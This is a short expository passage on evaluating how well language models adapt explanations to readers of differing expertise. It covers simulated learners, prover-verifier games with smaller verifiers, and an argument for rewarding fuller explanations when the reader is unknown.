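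The hard part is getting a language model to read as that person would. Soós and colleagues found that a description of the reader barely changed how well a model answered, so a judge told to imagine a beginner may still read like an expert. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) instead uses simulated learners who differ in background knowledge, vocabulary and ability to draw inferences, and who can hold misconceptions. A program chooses each answer based on a record of what the learner has mastered and remembers, so the language model's own knowledge can't affect it. In a prover-verifier game, a developer could vary the reader more crudely by changing the size of the verifier.

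Users also rarely say how much they know, so a model has to guess from the wording of the question, and it may explain too much to an expert or confuse a beginner. Confusing the beginner is the worse mistake, because a beginner who meets an undefined term may miss the point, while an expert can skim a definition in a few seconds. When the reader is unknown, it probably makes sense to reward the fuller explanation.
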